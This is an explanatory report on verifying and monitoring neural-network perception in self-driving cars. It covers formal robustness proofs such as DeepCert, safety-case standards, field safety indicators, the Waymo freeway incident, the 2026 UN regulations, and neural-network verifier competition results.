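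Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe how the tool works. Each kind of disturbance has a formula with a level ε between 0 and 1. For haze, the formula mixes every pixel *x* with a fog colour *C*:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C.$$

At ε = 0 the picture is unchanged, at 0.5 each pixel is half fog, and at 1 the whole picture is a single colour. For contrast, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the formula is

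$$x' = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{x-0.5\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)\right),$$

which makes bright parts brighter and dark parts darker. At ε = 0.5, a value of 0.7 becomes 0.9 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0.1. For blur, the tool replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, which gets wider as ε rises.

In test mode, DeepCert looks for the level at which the network first misclassifies a picture. It tries the middle of the range, keeps the half in which the answer changes from right to wrong, and repeats. Nine halvings narrow the range to less than 0.002. The search is fast, but it assumes that if the network is right at one level, it is also right at every lower level.

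In formal mode, DeepCert hands the question to Marabou, a program that solves systems of constraints about neural networks. For a picture *x* whose correct label is *y*, it asks whether there is any level ε from 0 to *p*, and any wrong label *j*, such that

$$f_j\bigl((1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon C\bigr)\ \ge\ f_y\bigl((1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon C\bigr),$$

where *f*ⱼ is the network's score for label *j*. If Marabou shows that no such pair exists, the network classifies that picture correctly at every haze level up to *p*, including levels that nobody tried. The paper gives this formal encoding only for haze.

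In one experiment, this difference led test mode to overstate the safe haze level about fivefold. A small network correctly labelled a picture of a truck, and test mode found the first error at a haze level of 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723. Between these levels, the network labelled the truck a car, then labelled it correctly again, and finally labelled it a bird. The test-mode search had landed in the later stretch of correct answers and missed the earlier error. Such misses seem to be uncommon, as the two modes agreed on all 30 traffic-sign pictures that the researchers checked in both.

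A haze proof also covers much larger changes than a proof of local robustness. For one of the speed-limit signs, the network tolerated haze up to 0.623. When the researchers let every pixel change independently, the limit for the same picture and network was 0.002, about half a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A second network had a higher limit for pixel changes but tolerated less haze, so a developer who compared the two by local robustness alone would have chosen the worse one for fog.

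Robustness scores still need interpretation. In the DeepCert experiments, one speed-limit class appeared almost immune to haze in the two most accurate networks because they assigned a blank, fog-coloured picture to that class. They would have reported that speed limit even when no sign was visible.

### How much fog is a haze level of 0.5?

The requirement gives fog levels as "low", "medium" and "high", while DeepCert produces a number. Hawkins does not relate that number to the three levels. The 2025 paper says the developer may argue that the requirement is met if 0.5 exceeds the fog levels expected in normal operation.

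A standard formula for fog allows a rough comparison. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as the distance at which 5% of a beam of light still gets through. If DeepCert's level is the share of an object's light that fog has replaced, an object at distance *d* has a haze level of

$$\varepsilon = 1-0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

For a sign 80 metres away, a fog level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog for a driver. When visibility is 100 metres, the level at 80 metres is about 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 32 metres to brake gently to a stop.

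On this estimate, the network in the example would support the 80-metre requirement only in light fog. The developer could make the car slow down in fog or exclude thicker fog from the ODD. Hawkins mentions a limit on fog as one possible result of verification.

### From a sign classifier to a road-scene detector

DeepCert checks image classifiers, which label a picture of one object, whereas YOLO has to find the signs in a whole road scene as well as label them. Hawkins does not explain how the developer applies DeepCert to YOLO.

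The formal experiments in the DeepCert paper used 32-by-32-pixel images and the smallest networks. The traffic-sign networks distinguished seven speed limits and had no class for stop signs. The researchers tested another traffic-sign network, "3B", but did not formally verify it. If Hawkins's "Model 3b" is named after that network, the haze curve in the example may come from testing alone.

Hawkins does not name the training dataset, but it closely resembles the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has more than 50,000 images in 43 categories, according to *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). Those images are mostly close-ups of single signs. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) reports that the corresponding German benchmark for detecting signs in road scenes has only 900 images, with about 1,200 signs.

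A proof about a detector has to cover the position of the box as well as its label. Cohen and colleagues first calculate an interval for each edge of the box that contains the edge for every permitted input. They then find the lowest IoU of any box within those intervals. If the true box is 40 by 40 pixels and each predicted edge is at most 3 pixels off, the worst box is 3 pixels too small on every side. Its IoU is 34²/40², or about 0.72, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5. The networks in that study were small and produced a single box, whereas YOLO proposes many boxes, then discards duplicates.

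York's researchers acknowledge the problem in the 2025 paper and propose a separate formal method for checking a detector's bounding boxes. Such methods are still far from being able to handle the networks that cars use. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of more robust detectors, describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models. The YOLO task in the 2026 competition for verification tools uses a cut-down network and images of 52 by 52 pixels (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

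A two-step design could make proof easier. Hawkins describes the detector conceptually as one step that finds boxes and another that labels their contents. If the developer built it that way, with a small separate classifier for the second step, DeepCert could be applied directly to that classifier. Its haze formula would also be more realistic, because all parts of a close-up sign are at about the same distance and fade equally, whereas in a road scene near objects stay clear while distant ones disappear. The first step could still miss the sign altogether, and a proof about the second step would not rule that out.

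### Using proofs to support an average

The requirement in the example applies to average performance over a dataset, while DeepCert verifies one picture at a time. For a classifier, a developer can connect the two by counting the pictures that DeepCert verifies. Suppose the verification set has 1,000 independent pictures of stop signs, and DeepCert proves for 930 of them that the label stays correct at every haze level up to 0.5. The classifier's accuracy on that set is then at least 93% at every level up to 0.5, which testing at a few chosen levels cannot establish.

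To apply the result to signs outside the set, the developer needs statistics again. With 95% confidence, the classifier withstands simulated haze up to 0.5 on at least about 91.5% of stop signs like those in the sample. The proof removes uncertainty about haze levels between those tested, but not about which signs the car will encounter.

Mean average precision is harder to support this way because it also depends on false detections and on how the network ranks its detections by confidence across all the pictures. A developer would need proven limits on the confidence and position of every box, including boxes where there is no sign. Neither version of the example includes such a calculation, so the curve that stays above 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 is best read as a test result.

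### Proof in York's AMLAS method

The example follows AMLAS, York's method for the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and each contributes part of the safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement on the network. The evidence may come from testing, formal verification or both, and the developer has to justify the choice.

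On paper, a developer could therefore meet a particular AMLAS requirement by proof alone, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 requires testing.

Under AMLAS, a developer who uses a proof must also argue that the property represents the intent of the safety requirement and that the mathematical model represents the real network and its surroundings. For the stop-sign detector, the developer would have to justify using the haze formula to describe fog on British roads.

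In the 2025 paper, the developer compresses the network to run on the car's computer, and then repeats the verification on that hardware.

York's influence limits what we can infer about ISO/PAS 8800 from the example. The 2025 paper lists a draft of ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported, and researchers at York helped to develop DeepCert. The use of a tool with a formal mode may reflect York's research more than ISO's text.

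Hawkins accepts formal evidence, but in this argument it would support only the sub-claim about fog, one of the six features in the table. Tests would have to cover the other five features and all the combinations. A developer who used DeepCert only in test mode could draw a similar haze curve and complete the same argument without a proof.

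## What do field monitoring and outside review add?

Field monitoring can reveal dangerous conditions that nobody thought to test, but often only after a car has failed in them. Outside reviewers and regulators mostly check how a company manages safety and how it argues that its cars are safe, and they largely let the company choose its evidence. A developer can offer them a proof about a neural network but could probably satisfy them without one.

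Hawkins's stop-sign example ends with verification and validation, before the car carries any passengers. After that, ISO/PAS 8800 relies on the measures in Clause 14, and UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators (SPIs). ISO 21448 has a similar stage, covered by a clause on the operation phase that ISO added when it turned the PAS that preceded it into a full standard. Betschinske and colleagues report that the developer must define a process for monitoring cars in the field.

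### From field data to a retrained network

ISO's preview of ISO/PAS 8800 shows only the headings of Clause 14, so this summary of its requirements relies on a secondary account. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the clause requires the company to define processes for keeping the AI system safe in use, have a way to respond when a risk becomes unacceptable, and re-approve any modified AI system before putting it back on the road.

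Some of this work has to happen before release. According to Hawkins's restatement of the requirements, the developer must identify AI safety requirements that support the measures taken during operation. For example, if nobody specifies that the car should save its camera images when two sensors disagree, engineers may have nothing to examine after a near miss.

UL's summary of the document gives the example of a training set that lacks one kind of animal, so the network misses or misclassifies that animal on the road. Suppose the animal is a wild boar, and a manufacturer has sold 10,000 cars whose emergency braking depends partly on the network.

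Field monitoring starts with data collection. If the network misses a boar, its output doesn't show the error, so the car needs some other sign that something went wrong. The radar may have detected an obstacle where the network found none, or the driver may have braked hard for no reason the car could identify. The car saves a few seconds of video around each such event and sends it to the manufacturer, where someone reviews it to find what the network missed.

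Next, the company evaluates the risk. Suppose it finds 12 such near misses in 60 million kilometres, or one per 5 million. If engineers estimate that one in 20 would have ended in a collision without the driver's help, they can expect one collision per 100 million kilometres and compare this with the acceptance criterion. This estimate is rough because the one-in-20 figure is a judgement and, with only 12 events, the true rate of near misses could plausibly be from one per 3 million kilometres to one per 10 million. The count also leaves out every boar that neither the radar nor the driver noticed.

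The manufacturer can take countermeasures before it has a better network. It could let the radar trigger braking by itself on forest roads at night, or switch off a hands-free function there. Clause 14 also has a heading on guidance for safe operation, so the manufacturer might warn drivers. These measures have drawbacks, since a radar that triggers braking without confirmation from the camera will sometimes do so for a drain cover.

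The last heading in this sequence covers retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. Revalidation is necessary because training on boars can alter any of the network's parameters, including those it uses to detect people. Suppose the old network missed 50 of 10,000 people in the test set and the new one misses 45. The new one may have detected 25 of the people the old one missed, but missed 20 whom the old one detected. If most of those 20 are cyclists in the rain, the update has introduced a new hazard. The overall miss rates would not reveal this, but the developer can find it by comparing the two networks' results image by image.

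Clause 14 also has a heading on "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the assurance argument, which suggests that the company should review the argument on a schedule, even without an incident. This makes sense because road conditions change. For example, boars may move into a suburb where the company originally assumed there were none.

It is unclear how many companies do all this yet. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis written with IBM, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 industry professionals and researchers about the use of ISO/PAS 8800, and six more about proposed improvements. They found that some individuals knew the document but that organisations did not formally apply it. The sample is small and mostly Swedish, though the first 12 people had an average of 21 years' experience. Late corrections are also expensive,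 according to the thesis, because fixing inadequate training data can take more work than rewriting faulty code. The team may have to collect new data, retrain the network and verify it again.

### Monitors inside the car

The car itself can detect some problems before they cause harm. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the perception module checks its sensors every ten minutes. If the camera's calibration is off by more than 2 pixels, or the GPS position has drifted by more than 10 metres, the car must recalibrate or switch to other sensors. Another requirement is that if the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres against the map over 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 kilometres per hour.

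These monitors work because the car can compare the measurement with something else, such as a map. They are much less useful when a network is wrong with high confidence. For example, a network can classify a sharp picture of a boar from a perfectly calibrated camera as a bush with 97% confidence, and no threshold on calibration or confidence will catch the mistake.

### A worked safety performance indicator

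UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI has a measured quantity and a threshold, and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Safe Autonomy's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a post on Koopman's blog, distinguishes SPIs from other performance figures. For instance, how smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers, but it isn't an SPI unless it has a threshold and supports a safety claim.

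The post mentions a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident could be the one that the budget allows, so the company has to look at the whole fleet to tell whether the car has exceeded it.

Suppose a driverless taxi company claims that its cars hit a pedestrian they detected too late at most once per 100 million kilometres. It checks the claim after every 50 million kilometres. At exactly the permitted rate, it should expect λ = 0.5 collisions in that distance, and the chance of three or more is

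$$1-e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)\approx 0.014.$$

The chance of at least one is 39%, so a threshold of one would raise many false alarms. The company therefore sets the threshold at three.

In the third such period, the cars have three collisions. This is a breach, and the company has to treat the claim as false, even though a fleet with exactly the permitted collision rate would reach the threshold in about 1.4% of periods. Engineers look for a common cause and find that each pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked delivery van at dusk. As a first response, the company makes its cars drive more slowly past parked vans in low light.

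The company then changes the safety case. The old claim relied on the network detecting a partly hidden person early enough at any permitted speed. The company splits it into separate claims for daylight and dusk, and the dusk claim depends on the lower speed. The old test results are no longer enough by themselves, so the company adds recordings of people emerging from behind vans. It also adds a second indicator that should give an earlier warning.

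The second indicator counts late detections, in which the car first detects a pedestrian less than 15 metres away although the person was visible from further off. Engineers can find these by tracing a person backwards through the recording. Suppose a late detection normally happens once per 100,000 kilometres, and the fleet has 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day. The company expects 14 late detections a week. If an update doubles the rate to 28, the company can notice within a week, because at the old rate chance would produce 28 or more in fewer than one week in a thousand. The collision indicator, by contrast, needs 250 days to complete one period.

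UL 4600 classes the number of collisions as a lagging indicator and the number of late detections as a leading one. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues report in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that the standard explicitly rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. Koopman (2021) gives other examples of indicators, including how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects occur in maintenance.

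Leading indicators are useful only if they predict harm. Late detections might double because the company starts serving a crowded shopping street, where cars drive slowly and the risk of serious injury is low. Late detections might also stay constant while collisions rise for another reason. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what happened, and adjusting the indicators.

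### What monitoring learns too late

A breached SPI shows that a claim is false, but the absence of a breach does not show that it is true. Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work for the Volkswagen group, identify this as a weakness of the method. An indicator may cover only some of the ways a claim can fail, and a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator.

Missed detections are especially hard to count, because the company needs to know about an object that the car did not report. A second sensor helps. Suppose the camera and lidar both detect 9,750 pedestrians, the lidar alone detects 50, and the camera alone detects 150. If the sensors fail independently, the number that both missed is about

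$$\frac{50\times 150}{9750}\approx 0.8.$$

But if heavy rain at night makes both sensors fail, the true number of missed pedestrians could be far higher, and the recordings would not show it. The company may never learn of the failure unless the car makes contact with a missed pedestrian or a witness complains.

Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", indicators of whether the other indicators work. One counts vehicle-level losses that occur without an earlier breach of a lower-level indicator. This is a sensible check, but it can reveal that the early warnings failed only after the harm has happened. Another detects new breaches that arrive before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones, in which case the company would have to restrict the fleet.

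Monitoring also depends on how often a dangerous condition occurs. If it occurs once per 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 270 million miles should encounter it about 27 times. If it occurs once per billion miles, the fleet has only a 24% chance of encountering it at all. Formal verification can cover a condition that has never occurred, but only if someone has thought of it.

### Waymo in 2026

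The robotaxi company Waymo has driven enough miles that monitoring should work well. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

This is strong evidence about average safety. Injury crashes are common enough among human drivers that a difference this large over such a distance is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the result depends on how Waymo chose the comparison group. The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to miles without a death. Waymo has also presumably changed its software many times over that distance.

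A fleet can have a very good average safety record and still be dangerous in a particular situation. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets.

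Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so the incident would not add to a count of injury crashes. An indicator that counted entries onto closed roads would have registered it immediately. The incident also shows why the cars in a fleet are not independent drivers. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake until somebody stops them, whereas a person may well read a closure correctly after another driver has misread it.

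The suspension follows the pattern Ratiu and colleagues describe, in which a company restricts operation while it looks for a cause, except that here the state imposed the first restriction. Outsiders therefore did not have to wait for the company's own safety process. The restrictions Ratiu and colleagues list range from lower speeds to grounding the whole fleet.

By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recall shows that a company or its regulator has recognised a defect. Until there is a fix, the company can only limit where or how the cars drive, or accept the risk.

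A proof of local robustness would not necessarily have prevented the freeway incident. The cars had to recognise that a whole stretch of road was closed and decide not to enter it. The error could have been in perception, the map or the planning software. A broader proof might have helped, but only if engineers had foreseen the situation.

### Audits of Waymo and Aurora

A year before the freeway suspension, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing firm TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance, through which people give the cars information about their surroundings. Over several months, the auditors compared both programmes with industry standards and best practices. A company can have a sound process for building and updating a safety case and still not anticipate a particular road closure, so the later incident does not show that the auditors were wrong.

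Edge Case, the safety company that worked with UL on UL 4600, did a similar review for the self-driving truck company Aurora in 2026. Edge Case spent three months on Aurora's safety case and, according to the announcement on Business Wire, found it well structured, actively maintained and "substantively aligned with industry best practices". The announcement adds that this emphasises the "maturity and readiness" of Aurora's driving system for American highways.

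That last step goes further than the finding. A safety case can have a clear structure and regular updates even if one of its central claims rests on a test set with too few foggy nights. The announcement describes the review as a thorough examination of evidence, so Edge Case may have looked for such weaknesses. But the quoted finding includes no failure rate or judgement on any particular neural network, so outsiders can't tell how closely the review examined perception.

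The reviewer's independence also matters. Few firms have Edge Case's expertise, but it has a stake in the approach it helped to establish and a disclosed board link to Aurora. Its finding may still be correct, but it provides less reassurance than the same finding from a body with no connection to Aurora, especially as the public cannot repeat the assessment.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

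Regulators can demand evidence that a voluntary reviewer cannot. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, a UN forum on vehicle regulations, adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation, number 185 according to the vehicle-rule tracker GlobalAutoRegs, sets out how authorities approve cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles with automated driving systems. Countries have to put the Global Technical Regulation into effect through their own rulemaking.

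The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk. UN News (2026) reports that this system must cover the full life cycle and be audited. Test environments, including simulations, must also meet strict credibility criteria. A manufacturer that relies on a million simulated kilometres must therefore show that the simulator is a good enough substitute for the road.

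The draft regulation also requires the manufacturer to submit a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. This is similar to UL 4600's approach, except that under the draft an authority can refuse approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the proposed Global Technical Regulation requires validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. A proof could therefore supplement these tests but not replace them, much as under ISO/PAS 8800.

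After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and, under the draft, report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities. The regulator can then learn from several companies' failures, whereas each company's SPIs cover only its own fleet. But somebody must notice an occurrence before it can be reported, so the reports also leave out missed objects that cause no incident.

The rules seem to contain few numerical pass marks. In March, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley makes the same point about the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the adopted rules as technology-neutral and performance-based,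 meaning they specify what the vehicle must achieve but not how. Such rules are unlikely to require formal verification of a neural network, although only the full text can show whether they mention it.

Two details could still affect how manufacturers verify AI components. The law firm Bennett Jones reports in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the duties extend to suppliers and software developers, so a company that sells a perception network may have to provide evidence about it. The firm also lists a prohibition on self-modifying systems. If this bars a network from changing its own parameters on the road, the network stays the same between approved updates, so tests or proofs about one version remain relevant until the next.

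A guidance document on interpreting the rules may eventually give more detail, but its drafters were still revising it in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May, GlobalAutoRegs reported that the open issues included the safety case requirements, system updates and how in-service monitoring would work in practice. Guidance on what counts as adequate evidence for a perception network would probably affect manufacturers more than the general duty to submit a safety case does.

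### National and European rules

The Global Technical Regulation does not bind American manufacturers directly. Sidley explains that each participating country must implement it through its own regulatory process. The United States announced its own rulemaking in July 2026, and China released its mandatory standard in August. Both texts would need the same check for requirements on AI components and mentions of formal methods.

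The European Union has a more direct route. Its main vehicle approval law incorporates UN regulations of the same type as Regulation 185, according to a legislative proposal from the European Commission (2025). An approval authority could then ask a manufacturer for its safety case as part of the normal approval process.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems covered by the vehicle-approval laws from most of its provisions, including its detailed requirements for high-risk systems (Article 2(2)). Under Article 107, however, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes further rules for AI safety components under the main vehicle-approval law. The requirements could therefore apply to a perception network later, through vehicle law. They include an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 15 mentions backup systems and protection against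 manipulated inputs, but not formal verification.

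## What can formal verification prove about a driving network?

Formal verification can prove that a small network's steering output stays within a set limit for every blend of a clear image and a foggy one, which is far more images than anyone could test. It can also search every state that a simple car controller could encounter and list those in which the controller acts dangerously. It cannot yet verify full-size object detectors. For any network, the guarantee is only as useful as the mathematical description of the inputs it covers.

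### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, the hidden values are 1.5 and 0.5, so *y* = 1. Suppose *y* must stay above 0 when sensor noise shifts each input by up to 0.1.

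The simplest method is interval bound propagation. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes it as passing upper and lower bounds on the values through the network layer by layer. Here *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Their sum lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and their difference between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output therefore lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. This calculation proves the bounds for all of the infinitely many input pairs in these ranges.

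If each input can shift by up to 0.3, the sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and the difference between −0.1 and 1.1, which ReLU turns into 0 to 1.1. The bounds on *y* become −0.2 and 2.1. Because they include negative values, the method hasn't proved the requirement, but it hasn't found an input that breaks it either. No such input exists, because the true minimum is 0.4. The lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which occurs at *x*₁ = 0.7, with the largest *h*₂, which occurs at *x*₁ = 1.3.

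A verification method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Interval propagation is sound because the range it computes may be too wide but is never too narrow. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with either a proof or a counterexample. Interval propagation is not complete. In this example, it proves the requirement only for shifts below 0.25, although the requirement holds for all shifts below 0.5. Soundness matters more for a safety case, because a false proof from an unsound tool is worse than the missing proof that an incomplete tool may leave.

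### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

One way to improve the result is to keep track of how both hidden neurons depend on the same inputs. For shifts of up to 0.3, the sum is always positive, so *h*₁ is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂. The difference can have either sign, but a straight line gives an upper limit on *h*₂ over its whole range:

$$h_2\le \tfrac{1.1}{1.2}\,(x_1-x_2+0.1).$$

Putting this into the formula for *y* gives

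$$y\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{12}x_1+\tfrac{23}{12}x_2-\tfrac{11}{120}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. The requirement therefore holds, and the new bound is close to the true minimum of 0.4. Replacing the bend in a ReLU with straight lines in this way is called linear relaxation.

Another way is branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each separately. If we split the range of *x*₁ at 1, plain intervals are enough. In the lower half, *h*₁ is at least 0.9 and *h*₂ is at most 0.8. In the upper half, *h*₁ is at least 1.2 and *h*₂ is at most 1.1. Both halves give *y* ≥ 0.1, so the bound holds for every input. A tool can also split on the sign of the difference. If it is positive or zero, then *y* = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is negative, then *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.9. Each case contains only linear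 formulas, which a solver can handle exactly, so a tool that keeps splitting this way is complete for ReLU networks.

Splitting can take a lot of computation. Each neuron whose sign is uncertain may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce about a million billion. Levy and Perl cite a 2017 result that exact checking is NP-complete. For problems in this class, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, and checking it only requires running the network once.

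Finding a counterexample can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because a network can encode the puzzle. Suppose we want to choose true or false for *a*, *b* and *c* so that "*a* or *b* or not *c*" holds, along with many similar clauses. If true is 1 and false is 0, the neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) gives 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but *a* − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is zero only when *a* is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes these quantities zero for every clause and variable is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

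NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many large problems are easy to solve. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual contest between verification tools, includes 100 puzzles of this type with up to 100 variables. Trying every combination would be impractical, but Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 puzzles in 2026.

### The procedure in ISO/IEC 24029-2

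ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a 23-page general AI standard on formal methods. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 does not mention it. The standard's public sample describes a three-step procedure. The developer builds a mathematical model that captures all the system's possible behaviour, states a requirement mathematically, and then applies a formal method to determine whether the system meets it.

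The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. For the small network above, intervals give a proof for shifts of 0.1 and an inconclusive answer for shifts of 0.3. For shifts of 0.6, the inputs *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −0.1 are a counterexample because they give *y* = −0.2. An inconclusive answer leaves the property undecided, and the developer can try a tighter method, allow more time, or claim the property only for the smaller range.

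The standard sorts properties into four kinds, and the choice affects what a developer can claim:

- Stability means that the output stays the same over a set of inputs. The developer can ask whether it holds for a given set or how large the set can be. For the small network, the answer to the second question is all shifts below 0.5.
- Sensitivity concerns how far the output moves. It suits networks that produce a number, such as a steering angle.
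- Relevance concerns which inputs affect the output most, for example whether a vehicle detector depends on the pixels that show wheels. The standard acknowledges that experts may disagree about this and suggests that they could vote.
- Reachability concerns behaviour over many steps, such as whether a controlled vehicle can ever get into a collision. It requires a model of the surroundings as well as the network.

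A developer who claims stability must state the sets of inputs and outputs to which the claim applies. Two networks' results are comparable only if the task, the set of inputs and the objective are the same. This rules out the common shortcut of comparing robustness figures from papers that used different image sizes or kinds of disturbance.

### What the best tools could verify in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. In July 2026 there were 13 tools, and the organisers ran all of them on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

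The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. This 94% success rate doesn't apply to neural networks in general, because researchers designed the problems for these tools and the participants voted on which to include. The table gives the winner's results on some of the tasks.

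| Task | Size of network | Inputs that vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million parameters | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
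| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Cut-down YOLO detector | not stated | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

Verification times for small networks have fallen sharply. When researchers first checked the aircraft networks, a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The winner now settles many of these properties in about two seconds. Its proofs for the TinyImageNet classifier often took 20 to 40 seconds.

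The traffic-sign result mostly reflects weaknesses in the networks rather than in the tools. The networks' designers restricted most parameters to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The best network labels 96% of German test signs correctly. Yet in 36 of the 45 problems, changing each pixel value by at most 15 steps out of 255 was enough to change the label, so no tool could have proved the network robust in those cases.

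Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network in the competition classifies 83.5% correctly and is proven to stay correct on 66.0% when each pixel value may change by up to 2 steps. A version for changes of up to 8 steps classifies 57.2% correctly and is proven to stay correct on 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same photographs correctly. A car maker would be unlikely to accept such a loss in everyday accuracy for protection against changes this small.

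### Can we trust the verifier?

In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one task, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs out of a possible 200, while the winner reported 123. The task's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so we can't tell from the results whether ACT was better or mistaken. The organisers penalised seven of ACT's answers on a different task, which is a reason for caution.

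Rounding can also make tools contradict each other. One task has 50 problems about a cruise-control network. The winner proved 34 of them and two other tools each found counterexamples to 17, so at least one problem has both a proof and a counterexample. This is probably because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. The organisers penalised neither result. Under the rules, a counterexample that misses the limit by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't invalidate a proof. A developer can reduce this risk by proving the property with a safety margin larger than any rounding error. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

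### Why published size limits disagree

Levy and Perl put the limit for exact methods at a few thousand neurons, whereas the table contains networks with up to 138 million parameters. The gap is partly because Levy and Perl are describing an early kind of solver that looks for exact answers, while the newer tools start with approximate bounds and split the problem only where necessary.

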